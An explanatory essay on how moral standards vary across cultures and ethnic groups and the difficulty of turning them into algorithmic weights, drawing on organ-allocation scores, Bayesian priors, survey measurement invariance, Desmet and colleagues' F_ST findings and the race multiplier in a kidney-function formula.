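# Cultural and Ethnic Differences in Moral Standards and the Problem of Putting Them into Algorithms

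## Moral standards, ethnic groups and starting values in an algorithm

People disagree about right and wrong, and some of that disagreement follows national, cultural and ethnic lines. A moral standard is a view of what is right, wrong, required or allowed, held by one person or shared by many members of a group. Computer systems now make or influence decisions that involve moral standards, such as which patient gets a donated organ, what a driverless car does when it cannot avoid a crash, and how a chatbot answers a question about euthanasia. To apply a moral standard, a program needs it expressed as numbers or in a form that serves the same purpose, and someone has to supply these starting values before the program handles its first case.

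A moral weight is the number a model gives to one feature of a choice. The United States publishes the moral weights it uses to allocate donated lungs. Every candidate for a lung transplant gets a score for each organ offer, and the candidate with the most points has first priority. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a page from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration, lists the parts of the score. The risk of dying on the waiting list accounts for 25 percent, expected survival after the transplant for another 25, and biological features that make a match hard to find for 15. Being a child and having previously donated an organ together account for 25 percent. The last 10 percent is for "placement efficiency", which depends largely on how far the organ has to travel.

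The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the American rules, uses rating scales to convert every possible value of a feature into a number between 0 and 1, which is then multiplied by the feature's weight. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Request for Feedback* (2022) explains that this allows features as different as blood type and waiting time to be combined in a single sum.

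In November 2025 the network's board voted to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent and reduce the other weights in proportion, so that each weight of 25 percent fell to 23.6. Suppose two invented candidates differ only in their danger on the waiting list and their distance from the donor. Candidate A is in more danger (rating 0.8) but far from the donor (0.2), while Candidate B is in less danger (0.6) and nearer (0.6). Under the old weights A gets 25 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 22 points from these two features and B gets 21. Under the new weights A gets 21.9 and B gets 23.2, so the change in weights alone moves the lungs from A to B. The board wanted to reduce the number of organs that go to patients outside the official order. Two doctors who direct the lung transplant program at Tampa General Hospital replied, in a comment that HRSA published in May 2026, that older patients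 with scarred lungs often depend on organs from far away and would be worse off under the new weights.

The network sought people's views before it set any weights for kidneys. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, describes how 431 people compared patient profiles in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). The weights derived from their answers varied between groups of participants. Transplant hospital staff made up 65 percent of participants, patients 10 percent, and the general public and others 1 percent. Larkin therefore gives the results twice, once with every person counting equally and once with each of six groups counting equally. Neither method is neutral, because the first gives hospital staff about two thirds of the influence, and the second gives the few people from the general public a sixth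 of it, so that each of them counts dozens of times as much as a hospital employee. The kidney weights were still under development in January 2025, according to OPTN (2025).

### Culture, nation, ethnicity and race

The groups in the kidney exercise were mostly occupational. Ethnic groups present the same choice of averages, and it is also difficult to say who belongs to which group.

A culture is a body of practices, beliefs and norms that people learn from one another and pass on. A nation is a people that forms, or regards itself as, a political community. In surveys, the respondent's country of residence usually stands in for it. Ethnicity is membership in a group with shared ancestry, language, religion or customs, as recorded by the person, an observer or a state. Race is a social category based mainly on appearance and descent. Its boundaries differ between countries and can change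 within one country in a single generation. The American health policy organization KFF recounts in *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024) that the US census classed Mexican Americans as White before 1930, gave them a separate category in 1930, and classed them as White again in 1940 after an organized campaign.

A woman born in São Paulo to a family of Japanese descent who now lives in Boston is Brazilian by birth, American by residence and Asian on a census form, and she may well call herself Latina. The Census Bureau would normally reclassify her as not Hispanic, because the federal definition of Hispanic or Latino rests on Spanish culture or origin. In 2020 the bureau mistakenly failed to do this for Brazilians. Pew Research Center's *How a coding error provided a rare glimpse into Latino identity* reports that the official count of Hispanic Brazilians rose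 from 14,000 in 2019 to at least 416,000 in 2020, about 70 percent of all Brazilians in the country, and fell to 16,000 in 2021. Any average of "Latino values" depends on which of those counts the analyst uses. Many people also have more than one label. In the 2023 data that KFF analyzed, about a fifth of White, Black and Asian Americans identified with more than one racial or ethnic group, as did 81 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives.

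Even within a clearly bounded group, people may disagree about morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* points out that people in larger societies often belong to groups, especially religious ones, whose code conflicts with their society's, and that they may side with the group. *Culture and Morality*, a psychology textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, therefore overstates agreement when it says that all members of a culture hold and agree to its morals.

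### What people believe is right, and what is right

The same encyclopedia entry separates two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, it means a code of conduct that a society, group or person endorses. In the normative sense, it means a code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. "Participants in the kidney exercise ranked medical urgency highest" is a descriptive claim that can be checked by counting their responses. "Medical urgency ought to come first" is a normative claim, and settling it with the same count would require a further argument that these participants' opinions should decide the matter.

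An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that an outsider can accept a description of a group's morality without taking on any duty to follow it. This is why anthropologists can report on codes they reject. But when a designer copies a survey average into a score, the average determines what happens to people. This move from describing a morality to applying it often passes without comment, perhaps because the number stays the same. The entry also discusses the philosopher David Wong, who calls himself a relativist and seems to think that cultures give different relative weights to considerations such as justice and responsibility to other people. If he is right, a table of weights can record much moral difference, but that doesn't settle whether the table has any authority.

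### Starting values and evidence

In statistics, a prior is the assumption someone brings to a question before seeing the evidence. If a woman moves to a new town, she might expect one morning bus in five to be late, based on her experience elsewhere. She gives this expectation as much weight as if she had already seen ten buses here, two of them late. Then she takes ten real buses and five are late. She adds the imagined buses to the real ones and gets (2 + 5) / (10 + 10), or 35 percent. Her neighbor also expects one in five, but gives it as much weight as if he had seen 200 buses. After the same ten rides, his estimate is only (40 + 5) / (200 + 10), or about 21 percent. If they had both seen a thousand real buses instead, 500 of them late, her estimate would be 49.7 percent and his would be 45 percent.

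A prior has both a value and a firmness, so people who start with the same value can still draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they hold it with different firmness. Enough evidence will bring them to agree, unless one of them holds the prior so firmly that no evidence can change it.

The rules of probability do not determine which prior to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with the example of a person who has seen a hundred black ravens. Depending on how she spread her confidence beforehand, she can consistently become more or less confident that the next raven will be black. Subjective Bayesians accept any consistent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased, which they usually take to mean spreading confidence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

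What counts as an even spread of confidence depends on how one describes the question, even though an even spread sounds like the obvious starting point for a system meant to favor nobody. Suppose we know only that a runner covers 100 meters at somewhere between 5 and 10 meters per second. The chance that she beats 7.5 meters per second is one half if we spread confidence evenly over the speeds, but one third if we spread it evenly over her possible times, from 10 to 20 seconds.

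A system that treats all groups alike therefore has starting values too. It begins with the same value for everybody, often taken from whoever answered in the largest numbers. If the system then learns from each person's own answers, the effect of that starting value fades, as it did for the woman at the bus stop. Otherwise, it remains permanently. Leaving a feature out gives it a weight of zero, which can be a moral choice with wide support. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked people which patient attributes were acceptable grounds for priority, and most rejected race. The researchers then asked for comparisons only between patients who differed on acceptable attributes.

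In the bus example, a guess about what a particular person values is a prior in the proper sense, and her answers can correct it. A weight in the lung score, by contrast, is a decision about what ought to count. Transplant records can show how many people die on the waiting list because efficiency gets 15 percent of the score, but they cannot show that this is too many.

### What a number for a value can mean

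Suppose a survey gives medical urgency a 30 and waiting time a 10. These numbers show at least that urgency ranks above waiting time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, calls a person's scale ordinal if only the order of its numbers has meaning, and cardinal if the distances between them also have meaning. He is writing about utility, the economist's term for how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences, but the distinction also applies to moral weights.

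Sometimes a system needs only the order. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. Freedman and colleagues used their weights only to break ties between plans that allowed equally many transplants, and they found that the exact weights hardly mattered as long as they put patients in the same order. That order significantly affected the chances of patients with hard-to-match blood types. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up, observes that the method pools the comparisons of all 289 respondents into one set of scores, so an algorithm built on it will always save a patient with the top profile before one with the next, even though some respondents disagreed with that order.

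The lung score needs distances, since the change from A to B above depended on five percentage points. The method behind the kidney exercise needs them too, as it treats a rating as a ratio. If someone gives urgency a 3 over waiting time, the method counts urgency as three times as important, and with only these two features the weights are 75 and 25 percent. But people who tick "3" may not mean that one feature is three times as important as the other.

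In the theory of risk, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced a stricter way to measure distances between options. Someone who prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to one between B′ and A shows that she values the step from A to A′ more than the step from B to B′. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that such choices only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance; Harsanyi disagreed.

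Comparing preferences between people is harder. Ana and Ben, for example, must settle on one of two rules. Ana's numbers are 1 for rule X and 0 for rule Y, and Ben's are 0 for X and 2 for Y, so Y has the higher total. If Ana's numbers are multiplied by three, X has the higher total. But the new numbers describe her just as well, because she would still make every choice exactly as before, including choices between gambles. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the general point that choice behavior is not enough to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

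The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case against comparing different people's satisfaction in 1932. An article on Mises Wire quotes the remark he borrowed from William Stanley Jevons, that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". The article adds that Robbins was willing for people to keep making such comparisons as long as they admitted they were bringing in a value judgment, namely that people have equal capacities for satisfaction.

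Harsanyi thought the difficulty was exaggerated. If differences between people's preferences come from their genes, upbringing and experience, then in principle one function, V(A, R), could give anyone's utility from their position A and personal characteristics R. Nobody knows V, but anyone who decides which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket relies on a rough estimate of it. These estimates can be meaningful even when they are wrong, though Harsanyi expected the errors to be worst for people whose cultural and social background differs greatly from one's own. A system that serves many ethnic groups has to make estimates for such people.

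The comparisons a system must make depend on its aim. Maximizing the sum of everyone's utility requires comparing gains and losses across people. Helping whoever is worst off, as Rawls proposed, requires comparing how well off people are. Averaging moral weights over 431 people requires at least the assumption that one person's 9 is as strong as another's. That assumption looks a lot like the value judgment Robbins described.

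### Goods without a common measure

The problems described so far arise between people, but they may also arise within one person if two goods have no common scale for weighing them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two items incommensurable in the basic sense if they "lack a common measure". Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in *Incommensurable Values*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use a stricter definition, under which neither item is better and the two are not equally good.

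The standard example comes from Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. According to this argument, then, neither career is better than the other, and they are not equal.

Several replies accept the example but resist the conclusion. One is that one career may be better, but nobody knows enough to tell which. Another, a version of which John Broome defends, is that "better than" may be vague in the way "bald" is, so that in borderline cases it is indeterminate which relation holds. Derek Parfit and James Griffin suggested that some things are only roughly equal, so a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. Chang holds that there is a fourth relation, being "on a par",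 and thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are related this way in creativity.

These replies differ in which choices they permit. If a justified choice only has to be no worse than any other option, incommensurable options pose little problem, and either career is justified. If it has to be the best or tied for best, no choice between them is justified. The more permissive rule seems to allow a person to keep switching between law and music, each time accepting a slightly worse career than the last one in that field. Andersson and Hsieh report the usual answer, that such constant switching defeats the purpose of having a career.

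Boot (2017) raises the same problem for public policy, where one option may be better for one value and its rival better for another. A weighted score cannot express this problem, because it gives two patients either different totals or the same total, and an extra hundredth of a point for either patient would break a tie. People who think "better than" is merely vague can accept this limitation most easily, since they can regard exact weights as an arbitrary but tolerable way to settle borderline cases.

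Some moral standards are hard to weigh against others. A participant in Larkin's exercise, comparing urgent patients with people who had once given away a kidney, wrote "Prior Living Donor wins every time", which no answer on a scale that stops at 9 can express. Griffin calls this trumping, where any amount of one good outranks any amount of another. Raz discussed people who feel insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, they are refusing to price companionship rather than putting a very high price on it, and the refusal is part of what having such a relationship means. Raz bases this on social convention, and Chang objects that incommensurability then depends on which conventions a person takes part in. This matters to designers of algorithms because groups may differ both in how much of one good they would trade for another and in which goods they are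 willing to trade at all.

### Whether a survey scale means the same everywhere

Group averages come mostly from questionnaires, and a questionnaire has to mean the same thing to everyone who fills it in before its averages can be compared. Researchers call this property measurement invariance. The usual model treats each answer as

answer = starting point + slope × underlying attitude + noise.

Configural invariance means that the same questions group together as measures of the same attitudes in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, so that a given change in attitude changes the answers by the same amount. Scalar invariance adds the requirement of equal starting points, so that people with the same attitude give the same answer on average. A difference between two national averages reflects a difference in attitude only if scalar invariance holds. If respondents in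 one country avoid the word "never" and tick 3 where others tick 1, the averages differ by two points even though the attitudes are identical. A translation that makes an act sound milder can also shift a country's average.

The World Values Survey asks people around the world how far acts such as taking a bribe can be justified. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* (2024) tested these moral items on 59,482 people in 44 countries and found that they lacked invariance overall, meaning they did not measure attitudes in the same way across countries. Six Southeast Asian countries reached only the configural level, where the items group in the same way but average scores cannot be compared. The study found averages comparable only for the North American and Australasian countries, so a table of national values could use them for only a small part of the world.

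Some researchers think the test is too strict. According to an abstract in European Values Study's *Measurement Equivalence?*, Christian Welzel, vice-president of the association that runs the survey, argues that it is one-sided to call a measure incomparable between countries just because the answers to its questions correlate differently within them. He and his co-authors would judge a measure by whether it correlates with the things it should, such as related attitudes or institutions. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject several of these arguments as conceptually and statistically mistaken. Their strongest point is that checking one measure against another across countries already assumes that the numbers are comparable. They also give two examples in which ignoring a lack of invariance substantially distorts the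 conclusions. Welzel's tolerance may be reasonable for a researcher who wants a rough map of how countries differ. It is harder to justify for a system that takes a national average as its first guess about a person, because scalar invariance is what makes those averages comparable.

Before the woman from São Paulo has answered a single question, a system could start from the average of Brazilians, Latinos, Asian Americans, people in Boston or everyone. It could then hold to that average loosely, like the woman at the bus stop, or stubbornly, like her neighbor. Real cases like hers in medicine, driverless cars and chatbots raise the same two questions. Which group, if any, should set a starting value, and how firmly should a system hold to it?

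## How much ethnicity and nationality tell about a person's values

A group's average is a good first guess about one of its members only if people in the group mostly agree with one another and disagree with outsiders. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) tests whether ethnic groups in 76 countries meet this condition. It defines a person's culture as their norms, values and preferences, and measures it by their answers to survey questions.

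Desmet and colleagues relied mainly on the World Values Survey, in which research teams around the world have asked samples of their countries' residents largely the same questions, in waves, since 1981. One question, which appears in the American Economic Association's *Diverse countries, diverse cultures* (2017), is whether most people can be trusted or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". The researchers combined the survey's first five waves, up to 2008, with its European sister survey. They kept nearly every question about values and dropped those that made sense in only one country. They then split questions with several unordered answers into yes-or-no questions, which brought the total to 941. The average country had asked 294 of these, and the average question had about 1,500 respondents per country.

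### Ethnicity as a predictor

For each question in each country, the economists fitted a regression, a formula that predicts an answer from facts about the person who gave it:

answer = base level + effect of ethnic group + effects of age, sex, education and income + remainder

The formula represents each ethnic group with an indicator that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everybody else. The number the regression attaches to an indicator is the average difference between that group's answers and those of people of the same age, sex, education and income in a reference group. A statistical test then checks whether all these differences could be due only to who happened to be interviewed.

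The economists set the test so that 5 percent of questions would pass by chance if ethnicity had nothing to do with the answers, and 43 percent passed. The share was 67 percent in South Asia, 63 percent in East and Southeast Asia and 62 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 31 percent in Western and Southern Europe and 17 percent in Latin America. Among questions on religion and morals, 52 percent passed.

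These results show little about how well ethnicity predicts one person's answers. Age, sex, education and income, which are among the facts a survey or company is most likely to have about someone, together accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in answers. Adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1 percent, so ethnicity is not an unusually poor predictor.

A small difference can pass the test if enough people answer. Suppose a country has two ethnic groups of equal size, and 55 percent of one and 45 percent of the other answer yes to a question. If the groups really agreed, a sample of 1,500 would show a gap of ten points or more only about once in ten thousand surveys, so the gap is easily significant. With 200 respondents, a gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one survey in six, so it would not be significant. With 40,000, even a one-point gap would be. The figure of 43 percent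 would therefore rise if the survey teams interviewed more people, even if nobody's values had changed.

### The share of disagreement that lies between groups

Desmet and colleagues measured how closely values are related to ethnicity using an index from population genetics called F_ST, or the between-group share. It is the fraction of all variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them.

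They start with the probability that two people drawn at random from a country answer a question differently. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions of people who give each answer, this probability is

D_total = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

They then work out the same probability for two people drawn from the same ethnic group, and average it over the groups, with larger groups counting for more. This is D_within, and

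F_ST = (D_total − D_within) / D_total.

*Breakdowns of social consensus* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg, 2016) illustrates the two extremes of F_ST with a society made up of two Ethiopian peoples, the Amhara and the Oromo. If two thirds of each group think children should be obedient, F_ST is 0, and knowing someone's group doesn't help you guess their view. If all the Amhara and none of the Oromo think so, F_ST is 1, and knowing someone's group is enough to tell you their view.

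Most real cases are much closer to the first extreme. In the example of the two equal groups that answer yes at 55 and 45 percent, the whole country splits evenly, so D_total is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Within either group, the probability of disagreement is 1 − (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.495. F_ST is therefore 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percent. Someone who guesses a stranger's answer knowing only that the country is evenly split will be right half the time. If she also knows the stranger's group, she can guess yes for the first group and no for the second, and will be right 55 percent of the time.

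On many questions even this small advantage disappears. If 80 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other say yes, F_ST is slightly higher, at 0.013, but the best guess is yes for everyone, so knowing a person's ethnicity doesn't improve the guess.

Across the 76 countries, the average F_ST between ethnic groups was 0.012, meaning that 98.8 percent of the disagreement was among people of the same group. When the economists treated whole countries as the groups, F_ST was 0.074, about six times as large, although the working paper's introduction says five. India had the highest F_ST between ethnic groups, but it was still below 0.074.

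For two groups of equal size and a question on which answers are evenly split overall, F_ST is the square of the gap between the groups, so the square root of each of these figures gives the corresponding gap.

| Groups compared | F_ST | Two equal groups with this F_ST would answer yes at | Correct guesses if one knows the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic groups within a country, average | 1.2% | 55.5% and 44.5% | 55.5% |
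| Ethnic groups within India | 5.9% | 62% and 38% | 62% |
| Countries | 7.4% | 64% and 36% | 64% |

Because F_ST squares differences, it makes them look smaller than the plain gap a newspaper might report, such as ten points between two ethnic groups. Both measures are accurate, but the gap is more useful to a politician who needs to know how two groups will vote, while F_ST suits a program that has to guess what a particular person thinks.

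The figures probably understate how much groups differ in their settled opinions, because some people would answer differently if asked again a week later, and the formula counts this as disagreement within the group. However, the figure for countries may also be too high, because this survey's moral questions failed the test of measurement invariance across 44 countries.

An average over all questions can also hide large differences on a few. The figure for ethnic groups varies little by subject, from 1.1 percent for politics and the environment to 1.4 percent for religion and morals and 1.7 percent for national identity. The subject matters more between countries, which differ a good deal in their views on religion, sexuality and outsiders but less in economic values and the qualities people want in children. Nationality is therefore a better guide to someone's view of homosexuality than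 to their view of private enterprise, though it is a weak guide to both.

The index has a known weakness when a question has more than two answers. Desmet and colleagues give an example with two equal groups and four possible answers. In one society, 90 percent of the first group choose b and 10 percent choose a, while the second group does the reverse, and F_ST is 0.64. In another society, the first group splits evenly between a and b and the second evenly between c and d. The groups now have no answer in common, yet F_ST falls to 0.33 because there is more disagreement within each group. Desmet and colleagues consider this a flaw and prefer another index, chi-squared, which compares each group's answers with those of the whole population. The two indices rank countries almost identically, so the choice hardly matters in practice. The lower figure also seems right for someone who wants to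 guess answers from ethnicity, because knowing the group raises the rate of correct guesses from 50 to 90 percent in the first society but only from 25 to 50 percent in the second.

Because groups differ so little, a country's ethnic diversity does not predict how much its people disagree. In the average country, two people chosen at random answer 53 percent of the questions differently. The figure ranges from 43 percent in Jordan to 60 percent in Zambia, and its correlation with ethnic diversity is almost exactly zero. Egypt and Pakistan, for example, are more ethnically diverse than Germany and South Korea, but their people disagree less about values.

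Two years later, in the American Economic Review article *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) again conclude that ethnicity significantly predicts values and that values vary far more within groups than between them. Their 2016 summary also gives the figure of 1.2 percent.

### What counts as an ethnic group

All these figures depend on how the economists sorted people into groups. The World Values Survey records each respondent's ethnic group and the language they speak at home, but in some countries one of the two puts all or nearly all respondents in the same group. The ethnic categories for Zambia were racial, and more than 99 percent of respondents were Black. But Zambians spoke 18 languages at home, and only 37 percent spoke the most common one, Bemba. In Venezuela everyone reported speaking Castilian, while the racial categories did divide the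 sample, with 43 percent in the largest, "Colored (light)".

Desmet and colleagues therefore used language in Zambia and race in Venezuela. For each country, they chose the variable that produced groups most like those in two widely used classifications. This meant they did not have to judge each country separately, but they relied instead on the judgment of the people who drew up those classifications.

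The measured overlap between ethnicity and values can depend on whether ethnicity is defined by race or by language. Racial categories would have put nearly all Zambians in one group, so F_ST would have been close to zero almost regardless of what they answered. With language, Zambia is among the countries where ethnicity and values overlap most.

Regions are also hard to compare because "ethnicity" usually means race in Latin America and language in sub-Saharan Africa. Ethnicity predicted the fewest answers in Latin America and many more in sub-Saharan Africa. Desmet and colleagues suggest that Latin Americans of different races tend to share a language and a religion, which would make race a weak marker of values there. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the Latin American result partly reflects defining ethnicity by race.

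A second African survey, Afrobarometer, asks people directly for their tribe or ethnic group. The economists used its data for 20 countries and found that ethnicity significantly predicted answers to 57 percent of questions, close to their earlier figure for the region. The share was 91 percent in Nigeria and 10 percent in Lesotho, where the listed groups were clans of a single people. A designer who uses a dataset's "ethnicity" column without checking what it records may get a people in one country, a clan in another and a skin color in a third.

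### Small differences and civil war

Even a difference of about 1 percent can matter. Desmet and colleagues compared records of civil wars between 1945 and 1999, in up to 69 countries, with three features of each country: how much its people disagree about values, how ethnically diverse it is, and how far ethnicity and values overlap. They controlled for income, population, terrain, oil, democracy and whether the country had been at war the year before.

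Ethnic diversity by itself had no significant effect on civil war. Disagreement about values was, if anything, associated with less civil war, perhaps because it is a sign of a tolerant society. Civil war was more common where ethnicity and values overlapped more. In a typical year, a country had about a 14 percent chance of being in a civil war, and the chance was about 2 percentage points higher for a country whose overlap was one standard deviation higher. This relative increase is about 15 percent in the working paper and 17 percent in Desmet and colleagues' 2016 summary. The published article also reports that countries with more overlap provide public goods less well.

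The causation could run the other way, since a war between two peoples may well drive their values apart, and the interviews took place between 1981 and 2008, after many of the wars. The economists repeated the analysis with only the questions on which the amount of disagreement had stayed stable over time, then with only the years after 1970, and then with only those years and respondents born before 1950. The effect of overlap remained, at between 10 and 15 percent. These checks make it less likely that the wars alone produced the pattern, but they do little to rule out that, in some countries, an old quarrel led to both the fighting and the difference in values.

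Desmet and colleagues see a parallel in genetics. In 1972 Richard Lewontin pointed out that differences between races account for a very small part of human genetic variation, and he questioned the concept of race on that basis. A. W. F. Edwards, Richard Dawkins and others replied that a small part can still be important.

Small differences between groups can add up over many questions. Suppose two groups differ by 55 to 45 percent on each of 100 questions, and that within each group a person's answers are unrelated to one another. Someone who knows only a person's group can guess any single answer correctly at most 55 percent of the time, but someone who sees all 100 answers can identify the group correctly about 84 percent of the time. Real answers are related to one another, so the 84 percent figure would usually be lower in practice. Still, two peoples may be right to think that they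 differ, even though neither could say much about what a given member of the other believes.

### How 41 groups rank people, animals and forests

The World Values Survey covers trust, work and politics as well as morals. A 2026 study in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* dealt only with a moral question, whose welfare people feel obliged to care about. Other researchers had mostly studied this question with American, British and Australian samples. Işıl Ayça Akkuş, Bastian Jaeger and their colleagues analyzed the answers of 6,561 university students from 41 cultural groups. Some of these groups were parts of a country, such as French-speaking and English-speaking Canada or the northern and southern United States. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*

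The students completed the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which lists 30 people, animals and other things, including a close friend, a refugee, a coral reef and a murderer. They placed each one in one of three concentric rings or outside them. The innermost ring, worth 3 points, is for those whose welfare the student feels personally responsible for. The next two rings are worth 2 points and 1 point. Anything the student thinks deserves no moral concern goes outside the rings and gets 0.

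The groups agreed on most of the order, with family and friends first and violent criminals last. *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, an earlier version of the study with 6,665 participants, reports that 11 of the 13 rankings in the usual American order held on average across the 41 groups. Countries culturally closer to the United States had a more similar order.

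The groups disagreed about nature and distant people, with only 21 of the 41 placing foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. In the earlier version, both cultures and individuals differed most in their concern for animals and the environment.

Individuals disagree about whether to put people or nature first, so this does not show a world divided into cultures that put one or the other first. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, used data from 7,443 students and about 640,000 people in large national surveys. At least a quarter of participants valued nature more than humans, and an earlier version of the work, *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, reports that about 35 percent had the opposite priority. When opinion is this mixed, a modest change in who is sampled can move a group's average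 from one side to the other. A program that stored "forests before foreigners" as the value of one of the other 20 groups would probably be wrong about many people in that group.

The participants were also a narrow group. They were students with an average age of 21.6, nearly two thirds of them women, and they leaned slightly to the left on average, so their parents might have given a different order.

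The scale is of limited use for deriving moral weights because a student can put the reef and the refugee in the same ring, or everything on the list in the innermost one, without giving anything up. If the reef gets 3 points and the refugee gets 2, we can infer that the student feels more responsible for the reef, but not how much harm to refugees the student would accept to save it.

### Change in national values over time

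An accurate average of a country's values may become outdated. National values moved apart between 1981 and 2022, based on answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures, although some scholars had expected them to converge on those of Western democracies as countries grew richer and more connected. The divergence was sharpest on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighboring countries became more alike over the same period.

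Growing wealth had different effects in different places. Incomes in Hong Kong and Canada rose by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people attached to teaching children hard work fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. Updating an old average for one country with the trend from another would therefore be risky, even if their economies have grown at the same pace.

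*Product-Based Cultural Change* (Maystre, Olivier and colleagues, 2009) uses the World Values Survey to measure how much the cultural distance between each pair of countries changed in ten years. The standard deviation of the changes was almost a third of the standard deviation of the distances themselves. If the distances typically vary by 30 points around their average, a typical pair moves about 10 points closer together or further apart in a decade. Some of this movement must be sampling error, because each wave of the survey interviews different people, but a ten-year-old table of national differences is probably out of date in places.

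*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers 150 unwritten rules about which behavior is appropriate in which situation, with 25,422 participants in 90 societies. These rules have also loosened, though societies still differ in how permissive they are and about what.

Drift probably also slightly lowers the between-group shares that Desmet and colleagues calculated. They pooled interviews conducted between 1981 and 2008, so if two people from the same ethnic group answered differently because they were interviewed decades apart, their difference counts as disagreement within the group.

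Desmet and Wacziarg's *The Cultural Divide* uses a longer-running survey of Americans to track their values from 1972 to 2016. It divides the population in 11 ways, including by ethnic origin, religion, income, education, region and sex. Disagreement among Americans, averaged over all the questions, rose somewhat after 1993, although it changed little on many issues. Differences between the groups accounted for an extremely small part of the disagreement.

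## A kidney formula that multiplied by race

For more than a decade, American laboratories commonly estimated kidney function with a formula that multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The multiplier was a medical estimate, not a moral value. But like a program that stores one set of values per ethnic group, the formula attached a fixed number to a label, and in both cases somebody has to decide who gets the label. Kidney function is easier to study because a clinic can check the estimate against a direct measurement.

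### Where the multiplier came from

The glomerular filtration rate is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter in a minute. A clinic can measure it directly by giving the patient a substance such as iohexol and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. This takes hours, so doctors usually estimate the rate from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. The estimate, or eGFR, is given in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size. A patient with an eGFR below 60 generally counts as having chronic kidney disease.

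Creatinine alone is a poor guide, because people with more muscle produce more of it. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a formula that also used age, sex and race. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the group pooled ten studies that had measured filtration directly, looked for the facts that best predicted it, and tested the formula on 3,896 people from 16 other studies. The first set of data covered 8,254 people, by the count in *Kidney function estimation equations*. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the formula is

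eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

Each year of age takes 0.7 percent off the estimate, and the last factor adds 15.9 percent. The researchers included that factor because Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than White participants whose kidneys filtered about equally well. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts that the researchers suggested an explanation, which was that Black people had more muscle on average. The formula used race in place of a measure of muscle, so it raised the estimate for a slightly built Black man but not for a White bodybuilder.

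### An estimate of 18 and an estimate of 20.9

Take a 54-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6. Without the multiplier, his eGFR is about 18. With it, the figure is 20.9.

In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney only once his estimate is 20 or lower, according to a presentation by SRTR (2024), the registry that analyzes national transplant data. Because the formula multiplies a Black man's estimate by 1.159, he can't start until his estimate without the multiplier falls to 17.3, while a White man with the same test results can start at 20. If that estimate falls by two points a year, the Black man starts about 16 months later. The average wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

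The multiplier also affected many people who were far from needing a transplant. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that dropping it would place about 981,000 more Black adults below an eGFR of 60 and raise the share with chronic kidney disease from 5.8 to 10.4 percent. Not all of them would get different treatment. Marika Cusick, who led a study of the change at Stanford, cautions in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that doctors do not decide on eGFR alone. Doctors had much less room for judgment when applying the transplant threshold.

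In the terms of the bus example, the formula used a prior about Black patients' muscles that no information about a particular patient's muscles could change.

### Who counts as Black

The formula required a yes or no answer to whether the patient was Black. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) takes its title from the check box for that answer. A yes raised the result by 15.9 percent, but the formula came with no rule for deciding which patients should be marked as Black.

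Suppose the man's mother is Black and his father is White. His estimate is either 18 or 20.9, and he can start waiting only if it is 18. A compromise multiplier of 1.08 would give 19.4 and let him start, but no study supports that number, and a doctor cannot tell how much muscle he has from his parents' race. *Eliminating Race From Kidney Function Assessments* lists the missing definitions and the growing number of mixed-race Americans among the reasons to question the use of race in medicine.

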